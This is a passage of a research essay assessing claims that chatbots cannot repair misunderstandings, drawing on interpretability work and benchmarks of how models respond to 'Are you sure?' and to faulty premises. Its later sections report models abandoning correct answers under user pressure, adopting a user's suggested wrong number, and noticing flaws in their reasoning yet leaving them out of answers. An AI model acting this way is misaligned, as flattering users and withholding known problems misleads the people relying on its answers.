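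The other three are corrections. When the user rejected the violin and named the bottle, ChatGPT retold the accident correctly, with the violin falling on the bottle. In another version, the user wrote "I did not mean that", named the bottle and mentioned the glass. ChatGPT apologised and advised caution, but didn't say how the bottle broke. Pütz and Esposito call this reply adequate, but can't tell from it whether ChatGPT had reconsidered the first message or was only responding to the words "bottle" and "glass" in the latest one.

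In the hardest correction, the user named neither object, writing that "the other thing" had broken and left small pieces of glass. ChatGPT replied that it sounded as if a bottle had been dropped and had shattered, but the user had dropped a violin on the bottle. Pütz and Esposito consider this a clear failure. They argue that if getting the accident right depends on the exact wording of the correction, ChatGPT's successful retelling was only "accidentally correct". They also point out that the replies reuse the user's phrases, such as the one about small pieces of glass.

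Yet the failed reply is the most impressive of the four in one respect, because the user's correction did not contain the word "bottle". ChatGPT had to use something from earlier in the conversation to connect "the other thing" with the bottle. It may have worked out that the user meant the object that was not the violin, or it may have picked the only thing in the transcript that is usually made of glass. A correction that said "the other thing broke" without mentioning glass would have helped to show which it did.

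ChatGPT got wrong which object fell on which. People drop bottles far more often than they drop violins on bottles, so the model may have replaced the unusual accident with the usual one. This is a failure of comprehension, since the user had plainly described what happened in the first message. But ChatGPT didn't fail to grasp the correction. The user wanted the bottle in place of the violin, and ChatGPT made that change in every version.

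### Is 9791 a prime number?

In the third conversation, the user asked a factual question, whether 9791 is prime. It is, since none of the 25 primes below 100 divides it. ChatGPT said that it wasn't, because 97 × 101 = 9797. The multiplication is correct, but 9797 is a different number. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", ChatGPT apologised and said that 9791 was prime. When the user asked again whether it was sure, ChatGPT went back to its first answer and gave the same multiplication as the reason.

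Pütz and Esposito describe this as correction, not repair, because the user already knew the answer. They infer that ChatGPT follows the direction implied by the user's messages rather than reaching a conclusion it is "convinced" of. In a footnote, they add that when they continued the conversation, ChatGPT returned to the right answer and kept to it. Their further experiments also suggest that on some topics users can't talk it into wrong answers, so the user's doubts were not the only thing that determined its answers. Later researchers have repeated the question "Are you sure?" on a much larger scale.

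ChatGPT took that question as a sign that the user suspected a mistake, which is a reasonable reading because people who ask it often do. Its wrong answer about 9791 is also weak evidence about its grasp of language, since few people could work out in their heads whether 9791 is prime. The number 9797 is the strange part, because a careful reader who knows nothing about primes can see that the reason in the first answer doesn't concern 9791. ChatGPT repeated this mistake in its third answer, when the first was already in the transcript. This is the article's best evidence that ChatGPT could fail to comprehend text in front of it, including its own words.

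### The argument in steps

Pütz and Esposito don't set out their argument as a list of premises, but it runs roughly like this:

1. A partner that understands the user notices when a message has two readings that matter, and tries to find out which is right.
2. A partner that understands a correction uses it to revise its reading of the original message, however the user words the correction.
3. A partner that understands a question keeps to its answer unless it gets a reason to change it.
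4. ChatGPT does none of this reliably.
5. Its conversations succeed anyway, because users supply the direction it lacks.

They conclude that such systems take part in repair without grasping what the repair is about, and that understanding is "reserved to human users".

The requirement to keep to an answer is the least useful test of understanding, since a nervous student in an oral exam can understand a question perfectly and still back down under pressure. The argument depends mostly on the claims about asking and about wording.

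### Failing to ask and failing to notice

People rarely ask for clarification either. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took real written conversations in which one person was teaching, supporting or persuading another. They had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each of that person's turns from the conversation up to that point, so the human and the model were responding to the same text. Teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8% of their turns, supporters in 3.1% and persuaders in 0.3%. GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6% of the teachers' turns and never in the others. GPT-3.5 asked less often, but if a missing question were a sign of missing understanding, most human turns would show that sign too. However, these figures cover all turns, not only the ambiguous ones.

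Training can discourage models from asking questions. *STaR-GATE* (2024), which presents a method for teaching models to ask, explains that developers usually use preference training to improve single replies, so models learn to answer from the first message alone. Shaikh and colleagues found that changing GPT-3.5's instructions raised the share of its supporting turns with a follow-up question from 11% to 42%. The share for people was 28%. The new instructions can't have improved the model's comprehension of English, so its tendency to ask few questions was at least partly a habit.

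The same experiment gives Pütz and Esposito some support. With the new instructions, GPT-3.5 asked clarifying questions, which are about something the listener has not understood, in 1.2% of its turns. But it was no better than chance at asking them where people had. The evidence is thin because these questions were so rare, but it suggests that instructions could make GPT-3.5 ask for clarification without helping it recognize where clarification was needed.

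Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, more directly separated noticing an ambiguity from asking about it. They used 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 had more than one reading. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each of three versions of the story. Ten models first answered the questions, then judged in a separate test whether each one was ambiguous. GPT-3.5 asked for clarification on 0.2% of the ambiguous questions, or about one in 575, when answering them, but called 65.2% of them ambiguous when judging them.

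GPT-3.5 also called 60.5% of the clear questions ambiguous, so its judgements were hardly better than chance and don't show that it noticed most of the ambiguities and kept quiet about them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, calling 55% of the ambiguous questions and 30% of the clear ones ambiguous, yet it asked for clarification on only 2.3% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie's title therefore fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet much better than GPT-3.5. Their instruction to answer directly must also have discouraged the models from asking for clarification.

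A model that judges a question poorly in words may still contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for such information in three small open models. They recorded the activity in a middle layer of each model as it processed a question, before it wrote anything. A simple classifier could use this activity to tell whether the question was ambiguous, with an accuracy of 91% to 95% on one set of questions and 94% to 97% on another. The signal was concentrated in a few units, in some cases a single one. When the researchers altered the activity of those units, the models shifted from answering ambiguous questions towards refusing or asking for more information.

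The classifier may have detected missing details rather than the existence of two readings, because the clear questions supplied details, such as a time or place, that the ambiguous ones lacked. The researchers also worked out how to alter the activity partly from cases in which the model had already declined to answer, so they may have found what controls declining. Even so, these models contained information about the questions that didn't show in their answers. Someone who saw only the answers would have concluded, as Pütz and Esposito did about the names, that the system hadn't identified any trouble.

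Pütz and Esposito could not have run this test because OpenAI did not publish GPT-3.5's weights. They may well be right that GPT-3.5 was bad at noticing ambiguity. Su and Cardie's figures support this, but the conversation about Mandy and Sara can't establish it.

### Wording, chance and the missing control group

A less informative correction should lead to a worse reply. People would also make more mistakes with "the other thing broke" than with "the bottle broke". Sensitivity to wording is evidence against comprehension only when two wordings have the same meaning, or when the missing information is easy to recover from earlier in the conversation. The hardest violin correction meets the second condition, because the first message included the fact that the violin fell on the bottle.

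But one reply per version can't show that the wording caused the mistake, since ChatGPT picks its words partly by chance. Suppose, with an invented figure, that it retold the accident correctly 80% of the time, whatever the wording. The probability of at least one bad reply to four corrections would then be

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

so a failure somewhere in the set would be more likely than not, even if wording made no difference. Repeating each version 50 times would have shown whether some wordings really did worse. If ChatGPT had been right in 48 of the 50 replies to one version and in five of the 50 to another, the charge of accidental success would have been hard to answer.

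No one gave the violin conversation to people, either. An experiment in *Repairs in a Block World* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, 2024) shows why that matters. Online workers told a simulated robot which of ten blocks to move and where to put it. The robot was designed to point at the wrong block or place some of the time, and the worker corrected it when it did. The researchers then recruited 22 other people to read these conversations, look at a picture of the table and choose the block that the worker meant.

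These readers picked the right block 68% of the time from the first instruction and 75% of the time after a correction. GPT-4o managed 30% and 41%, where guessing would give 10%. Some of the difference comes from visual skill, since the models had to locate blocks in an image and give their coordinates. Two smaller models did worse with corrections than with first instructions until the researchers trained them on the task. People were clearly better at using corrections, but they still chose the wrong block a quarter of the time after one. If a single bad response to a correction were enough to rule out understanding, it would rule it out for these readers too.

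In another footnote, Pütz and Esposito write that third position repair is strictly impossible with a chatbot because every turn is a new start for the model. The exchange only looks like repair, they add, because the screen presents it in turns. ChatGPT has no memory of its first reading, but the readers in the block experiment had none either. They had only a record of the robot's mistake, yet they could use the correction. Similarly, an employee who takes over a colleague's correspondence and finds a customer's message, "No, I ordered the blue one," can still send the right item.

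If starting afresh were enough to rule out understanding, as the footnote suggests, there would also be no need to test for it by rewording the correction and comparing replies.

Pütz and Esposito say that their examples illustrate a theoretical argument and are not a comprehensive analysis. The examples are two questions about names, a few versions of one accident and one number, all from GPT-3.5. OpenAI had already released a stronger model, GPT-4, by the time the article appeared. The examples show that GPT-3.5 could apologise for a misunderstanding and still get the story wrong, since one case is enough to establish that. They can't show how often it did so, or whether models with different training would do the same. The general conclusion about "LLM-based systems" therefore depends on the theory.

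### Whether any behaviour could count

Pütz and Esposito have a better reply to these objections than their examples might suggest. People who hear a correction go back to what the speaker said and find the other reading. They argue that ChatGPT doesn't re-evaluate the old text, but only processes it again as part of the input for new text. If so, a hundred good replies would be no more evidence of understanding than one, because all of them would come from the same process. This also explains why they give so much weight to the dropped bottle, the one case in which using the latest words and reconsidering the first message led to visibly different stories.

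However, this is a claim about what happens inside the model, and the replies are only indirect evidence for it. In another footnote, Pütz and Esposito call it an open question how such systems represent knowledge. Researchers can test whether a model keeps alternative readings, but only with methods that Pütz and Esposito did not use.

Without that evidence, their interpretation is hard to refute, because they attribute a bad reply to a lack of understanding and a good one to luck or the user's help. They end by invoking Garfinkel's documentary method of interpretation, but sceptics use that method too. The same four replies fit either view. Someone who assumes that ChatGPT understands will see the dropped bottle as a slip by a system that had grasped the correction, while someone who assumes that it doesn't will see the correct retelling as an accident.

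Luhmann's theory doesn't give us a way to choose between them either. If ChatGPT had handled every version perfectly, Esposito could have credited it with greater skill at communicating, which in her account doesn't require understanding. Luhmann's own definition of understanding requires only that a receiver distinguish what someone says from why they say it, and it concerns how the communication continues, not anyone's private thoughts. When the user asked "Are you sure?", ChatGPT responded to the suspicion behind the words, much as a human receiver would. Esposito would not count this as understanding because she holds that algorithms have no thoughts, but that is a premise of her theory rather than a finding about ChatGPT.

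The article makes a testable claim. Its subtitle is "How ChatGPT relies on humans to repair conversational trouble", and reliance comes in degrees. If users do the repair, a chatbot's success should depend on how much of the answer their corrections contain, and researchers can check that without settling what understanding is. The authors say their approach makes the question of whether models grasp the world less urgent. Their advice to teach users a new way of communicating would apply even if chatbots understood a good deal, because a partner that understands can still be wrong about 9791.

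### Co-text and context

In *Co-textual dopes*, Pütz (2025) puts more weight than before on explaining the successes, and asks how a chatbot can write replies that suit a situation to which it has no access. Like Durt, Pütz starts from the difference between co-text, the surrounding words, and context, which for the violin message includes the room, the glass on the floor and whatever the user had planned for the evening. A model receives only co-text, first in training and then in each conversation, where the user and the chatbot produce it together. "Dopes" appears to allude to Garfinkel's "cultural dope", the imaginary person in some sociological theories who merely acts out what the culture prescribes.

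Pütz allows that chatbots take part in contextualisation (establishing what situation the words belong to), but only passively. The co-text has to contain suitable cues, and the user has to guide the system towards the relevant context. In the uncorrected version of the violin conversation, for example, the user mentioned small pieces of glass. This put a fact about the room into the text, and ChatGPT switched from the violin to the bottle without needing access to the room itself.

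Durt offers a reason why this works so well. Models learn patterns from how people use language, and people use language to make sense of situations, so the patterns carry traces of those situations. People who write about small pieces of glass on the floor usually go on to mention sweeping them up or wearing shoes. A model that has learned this can give fitting advice about a room it cannot observe.

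This account is better than the claim that the good replies were accidents, because it explains why they are so common. A chatbot that asks "Was it the violin or the bottle?" is also hard to describe as passive, because it acts on its own initiative to get the user to add the missing context to the co-text. Developers can train models to do this. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant with such training worked with human partners on a task based on images. Its results were closer to the reference than those of the untrained version, and it used fewer than half as many tokens per round and asked fewer yes-or-no questions. The passivity that Pütz describes may therefore come more from how developers have trained chatbots than from the chatbots' lack of access to the situation.

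That lack of access does not by itself show that a chatbot fails to comprehend. Pütz notes that people also rely mainly on co-text to make sense of an interaction with a chatbot. Someone who reads about the violin in a letter has never been in the room either, but she would work out from the pieces of glass that the bottle had broken, because she knows about violins, bottles and what happens when they collide. The distinction between co-text and context does not settle whether a model has anything equivalent to her knowledge and uses it when a correction arrives.

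## Does a model keep more than one reading of a sentence and revise its first?

Pütz and Esposito write that when a user corrects a chatbot, it does not preserve alternative interpretations of the user's words, and that it processes the old text again without re-evaluating it. Researchers can check both claims because they know how language models process text and can measure some of what happens inside them.

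### What a later word can change

A model represents each token as a vector, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, explains how a head does this. For the token at position t, the head computes a query q, which encodes the information it needs. Each token j has a key k_j, which encodes what it can offer, and a value v_j, which is the information itself. The head compares the query with the keys and gives token j the weight

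w_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / [exp(q · k_1 / √d) + … + exp(q · k_t / √d)]

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. It then adds this blend to the token's vector:

w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_t v_t

Suppose that when the head processes "it" in the violin message, "violin" scores 2, "bottle" scores 1 (invented numbers), and the other tokens get almost no weight. The weights are then about 0.73 for "violin" and 0.27 for "bottle", so "it" receives information from both words.

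Both sums stop at position t, so a token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. This is called causal attention. It applies in every layer, so later words never affect the internal state at an earlier one. If "baseball" came after "bat" in Keller and Eisenmann's example, it couldn't remove the animal features from "bat". Similarly, "No, the bottle broke" can't change the state at "it" in the user's first message. Pütz and Esposito are right that the model doesn't go back and correct its processing of earlier text.

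But the model can compute a new reading as it processes the correction and writes its reply. Each new position can draw on "dropped", "violin" and "bottle" and combine them with what the user has just written. Similarly, a ship's officer may not erase a log entry but can correct it in a later one.

With causal attention, new text can't change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software can store them in a cache and compute only those of the new tokens. A company may keep this cache between turns, or delete it and rebuild it from the transcript. The result is the same either way, apart from rounding. So when a correction arrives, the states at the first message are the same as when the model wrote its mistaken reply, and they still contain both readings if they did then.

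A model can do only a limited amount of rethinking in one pass through the network. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, an attention head in layer 3 can use only what earlier positions had computed by layer 3, even if they computed something more useful in layer 30. Writing a token gets around this limit because the result of all the layers becomes input to the first layer. A reasoning model might write, "The violin fell on the bottle, so 'the other thing' is the bottle." Every later step can then use the new reading from the first layer. GPT-3.5 didn't write such reasoning before replying, so it had to reinterpret the accident while composing its apology.

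### Why a reply hides the alternatives

Suppose a model gives 60% probability to the reading in which the violin broke and 40% to the one in which the bottle broke. Its reply will normally state only one of them. Once the software has picked the token "violin", the model continues with sympathy for a violin. The transcript doesn't show the 40%, and a model that gave the violin reading 99% could have written the same reply.

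The difference matters when more information arrives. Say that people mention glass on the floor 30% of the time after breaking a bottle and 2% of the time after breaking a violin. If the user now mentions glass, an ideal reader who started at 40% should raise the probability of the bottle to

(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91

A reader who first gave the bottle a 1% chance would reach only 13%, and one who had ruled it out would stay at zero. Researchers have to measure a model's probabilities or look at its internal states to find out whether it kept the second reading.

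### Garden-path sentences

Psychologists study how people revise their reading of a sentence by using garden-path sentences, whose beginning suggests a structure that the rest rules out. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill". Most readers assume that the politician signed the bill, and a comma could follow under that reading. If the next word is "was", the bill must be the subject of a new clause. The probabilities that a model assigns to the comma and to "was" are therefore a rough measure of how strongly it favors each reading.

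Hanna and Mueller studied the internal activity of two small open models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b, using sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that separate this activity into simpler features. In Pythia, some of these features responded to subjects, objects or the ends of clauses. When the researchers turned up the subject features, switched off the object features and adjusted the clause-end features, the model's preference for the comma reversed. Altering the same number of randomly chosen features had no such effect.

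When Pythia processed an ambiguous fragment, features for both readings were active at once. A classifier trained to recover grammatical structure from the model's states also gave moderate probability to both. The claim that such systems don't preserve alternative readings is therefore false for at least one model, Pythia, which is far smaller than GPT-3.5.

But a model can preserve a reading without using it. The researchers gave Gemma complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked, "Did the boy feed the chicken?" The answer is no, because somebody fed the chicken to the boy. Gemma got 83% of such questions right for one sentence structure and 71% for another, compared with 50% for guessing on either. But the features it used to answer had almost no overlap with those that had distinguished the two readings, and altering the earlier features barely changed its answers.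 It didn't seem to build new grammatical features either. Many of the features that influenced its answers simply favoured "yes" and were otherwise active on phrases like "Of course".

This supports Pütz and Esposito's suspicion that a model can answer correctly without reconsidering the sentence. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the features the researchers selected account for only part of what the models do, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some that carry out reanalysis. They also distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognising it. A model may have two readings active without detecting that they conflict, and it would need to detect the conflict to ask a clarifying question when one is needed. The units that signalled ambiguous questions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may come closer to recognition.

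Larger models also have trouble with garden paths. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and models on sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by the question "Did the man hunt the deer?" People answered 37% of these questions correctly, and the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 78% correctly. The comparison favours the models, because people saw one word at a time and couldn't look back.

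The scoring was also harsh. The researchers counted "yes" as wrong, though they acknowledge that the sentence leaves the question open, and a man hunting near a deer may well be hunting it. People often answered "yes" even to "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which is not a garden-path sentence. "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" is a better test, since "the boy washed" means he washed himself. Changing the order of the clauses made a bigger difference in sentences like this, for both people and models.

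The researchers also asked models to split each sentence into two. Almost all the models did this correctly more than 90% of the time when the clauses were in the easy order. All of them did worse with the garden-path order, sometimes including the deer in the sentence about hunting. So a model's output can still reflect a first reading even when the model has been given the whole sentence.

### What written reasoning adds

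In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), the same researchers tested 31 models on seven difficult structures, four of them garden paths. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored 46.8% on the garden paths and 93.7% on the other three structures, while people scored 25.8% and 32.4% respectively. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that the other structures mainly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, whereas a garden path requires a reader to discard a wrong interpretation.

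With its reasoning effort set high, GPT-5 gained between 29 and 55 percentage points on each garden-path structure, reaching scores between 81% and 94%. The model and the sentences were the same, so the improvement came from the additional reasoning before the answer. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can abandon a first reading when it reasons for longer. Reasoning first doesn't help every model, though, since the smallest Qwen model lost between 28 and 51 points when it did so. In the earlier study, prompting models to think step by step made no significant difference, which suggests that training a model to reason matters more than instructing it to.

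Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, gave models a harder task of this kind. They replaced the content words of a text with nonsense and asked the models to translate it into normal English. In one of their illustrations, a man "lorped it on the molp", and nobody could guess what he did without knowing that there was nowhere else to leave the car. Many of the clues to a nonsense word come after it, so the model has to work out much of the word's meaning at later positions.

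GPT-5.1 translated a passage in which nonsense words had replaced some of the original words. It rendered a description of people being "haiveed" to a man who "sproles into an ghitch flount" as one about meeting a man who moves into an apartment building. The original was an unpublished student essay, so the model can't have memorised it. Across 150 passages, the translations had an average similarity of 0.59 to the originals, compared with 0.43 to other passages of the same genre. Models with only pretraining couldn't do the task, and models trained to follow instructions but not to reason did it badly. We would expect this pattern if written reasoning helps a model reinterpret earlier text, although the reasoning models had other advantages too.

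### Keeping track of a changing situation

To understand a correction about the violin, a model must also represent the accident, including which object is now broken. Beckmann and Queloz describe the clearest demonstration of this ability, which used the board game Othello. In Othello, a player changes the colour of the opponent's discs by trapping a line of them between two of their own, so a disc that starts black may be white ten moves later.

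Researchers trained a small model called Othello-GPT only on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games with an opening left out of its training. Another team then trained 64 simple classifiers, one per square, to work out the board from the model's internal state at the latest move. The classifiers were almost always right. When researchers altered that state to change a disc's colour, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

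Causal attention prevents Othello-GPT from updating its state at an earlier move, just as it prevents a chatbot from updating its state at the word "it". Othello-GPT instead computes the current board at the newest move. After a correction, a chatbot could use the same method to identify what broke.

The researchers who built Othello-GPT had already tried simple classifiers, which failed because they looked for "black" and "white" discs. The second team succeeded by looking for "mine" and "yours". A negative result like the one for Gemma may therefore mean only that researchers looked for the wrong categories.

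Othello-GPT shows that learning to predict the next token can produce an internal model of a changing situation. It doesn't show that a chatbot has such a model of every situation its users describe, since they can describe almost anything and Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules. Even in Othello, the model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board towards the end of a game, perhaps because cruder heuristics were then good enough.

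### Words the model has not written

A model can also represent a word it has not yet written. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that Anthropic had found Claude planning ahead when it wrote poetry. In one case, after a line ending in "grab it", Claude had the word "rabbit" active internally before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit".

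Planned rhymes are evidence that a model considers more than the next word. More recently, Anthropic described a set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a particular word, that can be active without Claude writing the word. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote a commentary accompanying the research, reproduced some of the findings on another company's open model. If a chatbot replies about the violin, its pattern for "bottle" might still be active. But planning a rhyme is different from keeping a second reading of someone else's sentence, so researchers would need to test for that directly.

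### A mix of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz argue that such findings justify speaking of understanding in language models. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and their evidence for its simplest level includes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When Anthropic set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, Claude generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

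Their example of the highest level is a small network that learned to add numbers that start again from zero at 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. It first memorised its examples, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get new sums right too. It had learned to turn each number n into an angle of 360° × n/113 and add the angles, which start again from zero at 360° as the numbers do at 113.

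But Beckmann and Queloz also call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which crude shortcuts operate alongside good methods and may override them. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly processed the logic of simple arguments, but other mechanisms that responded to the content could override it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. Something similar may have happened when GPT-3.5 wrote that the user had dropped a bottle. It could have represented the unusual accident correctly and still described the usual one.

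If so, the quality of a reply doesn't prove whether the model reconsidered the first message or was able to. Researchers would have to trace what produced each reply, which is still very hard to do in a large model. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand models' mechanisms completely, which had proved difficult, and towards work more immediately useful for safety. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a chatbot may revise a reading without leaving any sign in the text.

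Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights, and that they often don't need tools like sparse autoencoders. Even if this is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not by itself explain why a model wrote "violin" on one occasion and "bottle" on another.

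## Do newer models notice and repair misunderstandings?

Researchers can measure how often a model notices trouble in a conversation, and how it responds when a user points the trouble out, without looking inside the model. Pütz and Esposito had few such measurements to draw on. In 2023, Vevake Balaraman and colleagues found that GPT models often failed to use third position repair properly. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) mention that study in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* and ran a much larger test of their own.

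### Three ways to challenge an answer

Lachenmaier and colleagues used 5,111 maths word problems. Of these, 2,511 had a right answer and 2,600 had none, for instance because they described something impossible. One of the unanswerable problems was how many crayons Faye has if she puts −6 crayons in each of 16 rows. A sensible reply would point out the mistake, but Claude multiplied the numbers and answered −96.

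Five models answered every problem: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Microsoft's Phi-4, the small open model Mistral 7B, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then continued each conversation separately with three follow-ups. The first was "Are you sure?", the second named the model's answer and asked whether the model was sure that answer was correct, and the third was "Shouldn't it be 36?" They picked 36 because it is a plausible size but not the answer to any answerable problem, so the suggestion was always misleading.

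This table shows the share of first answers that were right, then what happened to the answerable problems after a challenge. The ranges cover the three follow-ups.

| Model | Right at first, answerable | Right at first, unanswerable | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 12–24% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
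| DeepSeek | 95% | 18% | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral | 85% | 40% | 63–92% | up to 62% |

An appendix to the paper reports that, after the follow-ups, DeepSeek got 37% of the answerable problems right and Mistral got 40%. These figures conflict with the main text, where the shares of right answers that the models kept imply accuracies of at least 59% and 62%. The table therefore uses the main text's retention rates.

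The low scores on unanswerable problems can understate how often the models noticed something wrong, because the researchers told them to put their final answer in a box and scored only the box. A reply that warned about the negative crayons and then boxed −96 counted as wrong. To find such warnings, the researchers trained a simple classifier on answers that two people had labelled. It estimated that Claude mentioned the flaw in 70% of its wrong answers to unanswerable questions, and Phi-4, the lowest, in 42%. If so, Claude either declined to give a number or mentioned the flaw about 82% of the time (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.70 ≈ 0.82), and DeepSeek about 62% of the time. The classifier was right in only three cases out of four, so these figures are rough, but Claude clearly noticed more than its score of 42% suggests.

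### Stubborn models and changeable ones

Good repair changes wrong answers and leaves right ones alone. GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek corrected about two-thirds of its wrong answers but also abandoned many right ones. Because most of its answers were right to begin with, asking "Are you sure?" on 100 answerable problems would have led it to abandon about 41 right answers and correct about three wrong ones.

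When the three most accurate models had answered an answerable problem correctly, the wording of the challenge made little difference to whether they kept their answer. Mistral, the weakest model on the answerable problems, kept 92% of its right answers when the follow-up repeated the answer but only 64% after a bare "Are you sure?" Pütz and Esposito described the same dependence on wording.

On answerable problems, Claude kept 98% of its right answers whatever the follow-up, so it wasn't the second-guesser that the paper's title calls it. It revised wrong answers more readily than GPT-4o did, but it gave only about 50 wrong answers, so its correction rates in the table represent only six to 12 problems.

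On the unanswerable problems, however, the two neutral questions helped. After either one, Claude withdrew between 34% and 46% of the numbers it should not have given. After "Shouldn't it be 36?", it withdrew only 13%. It answered 36 to 1,127 of the 2,600 problems, roughly 200 times as often as after the neutral questions. The paper's percentages imply that at most about 590 of those answers replaced an earlier wrong number. The rest must have come from problems that Claude had rightly declined to solve, so it abandoned about half of its correct refusals when a user suggested a number.

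Going along with the user may make some sense when a problem leaves out a quantity, because a user who proposes 36 may seem to know something the problem doesn't mention. That doesn't justify accepting 36 in the case of the negative crayons. The same suggestion didn't shift GPT-4o's answers towards 36 on either set of problems.

Lachenmaier and colleagues class these follow-ups as third position repair, but they test something narrower than a correction of a misunderstanding. When Ana says that she meant the wine glasses, she tells Ben something that only she can settle. "Are you sure?" asks the model to check its work. In this experiment the question followed right and wrong answers alike, so it gave no information about whether an answer was right, and a model that ignored it would have lost only a chance to check.

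### Newer models under pressure

All five models now have successors, but the newer models' results do not show steady improvement. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, "Are you sure?" after they answered 200 reasoning and maths questions. GPT-5.2 dropped 72 right answers and corrected six wrong ones, while Claude dropped nine and corrected ten. Although the questions were different, GPT-5.2 changed its answers far more readily here than GPT-4o had in the larger study, so stubbornness doesn't seem to persist across one company's models.

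Part of the explanation may be how much a model can write before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both corrected mistakes and abandoned right answers, and finds that the balance between them depends on how long the model's reply is allowed to be. When a model has room to reason, even an uninformative challenge can usefully prompt it to check its answer. In *Not One Belief* (2026), however, uninformative challenges led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. Room to write might explain this disagreement too, given how much GPT-5 benefited from longer reasoning on garden-path sentences.

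Models also change their answers when nobody challenges them. To allow for this, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared every challenged conversation with a copy from which they had deleted the user's challenge, leaving only the request to answer again. They measured the effect of a challenge as

effect = P(answer changes | challenge) − P(answer changes | no challenge)

If a model changed its answer 20% of the time after a challenge and 15% of the time without one, the challenge would account for only five percentage points. Subtracting the unchallenged rate can make a large difference, because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers under no pressure in one set of arithmetic problems.

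Huang and Zhang tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, mainly on 240 short stories in which someone does something that may or may not be wrong. Their results suggest that models aren't simply firm or weak. GPT-5 mini's verdicts moved by 38 points when the user stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence, but by only five when the user expressed mild doubt without offering an opinion. Haiku 4.5's verdicts moved less in response to the opposite opinion (13 points) than to mild doubt (22 points). Across ten of the models, susceptibility to opinions had almost no correlation with susceptibility to doubts.

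Most models moved far more on stories about which their own answers already varied, by nearly 40 points on average. We would expect the same of people, and since the researchers did not treat any verdict as correct, changing one's mind about a borderline story is not an error. Opus 5 did not move even on those stories. The study also included sums, which do have right answers, and the results show why a changed answer alone is weak evidence of understanding. One model reworked the calculation and corrected itself, as a partner who understood the challenge should, while another abandoned right answers without writing out any work.

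### Noticing a problem and not mentioning it

Without a challenge to show where a problem might be, a model has to notice the problem itself and then decide whether to mention it. Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, separated these two steps with 4,623 requests for recommendations, each containing one faulty premise. In one, a user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue the model must use doesn't list type sizes.

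On average, eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, pointed out the fault in 51.5% of their final answers. They objected to only 0.55% of faultless requests. For seven of the models, the researchers could also read the reasoning that came before the answer. In 26.9% of the cases where these models identified the fault in their reasoning, they left it out of the answer (19.9% for GPT-5.5 and 30.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash). The answers alone therefore understate how often the models noticed the fault, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with ambiguous questions.

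The omissions were most common when the user had left out information the model needed, which is also when a clarifying question would help most. In those cases, models omitted from their answers 73% of the faults they had caught in their reasoning. The published counts imply that they caught only about 41% of these faults in their reasoning, so most went unmentioned in both the reasoning and the answer. Detection improved as the reasoning got longer, but fell sharply for the longest tenth of responses, possibly because models reason longest about the hardest requests.

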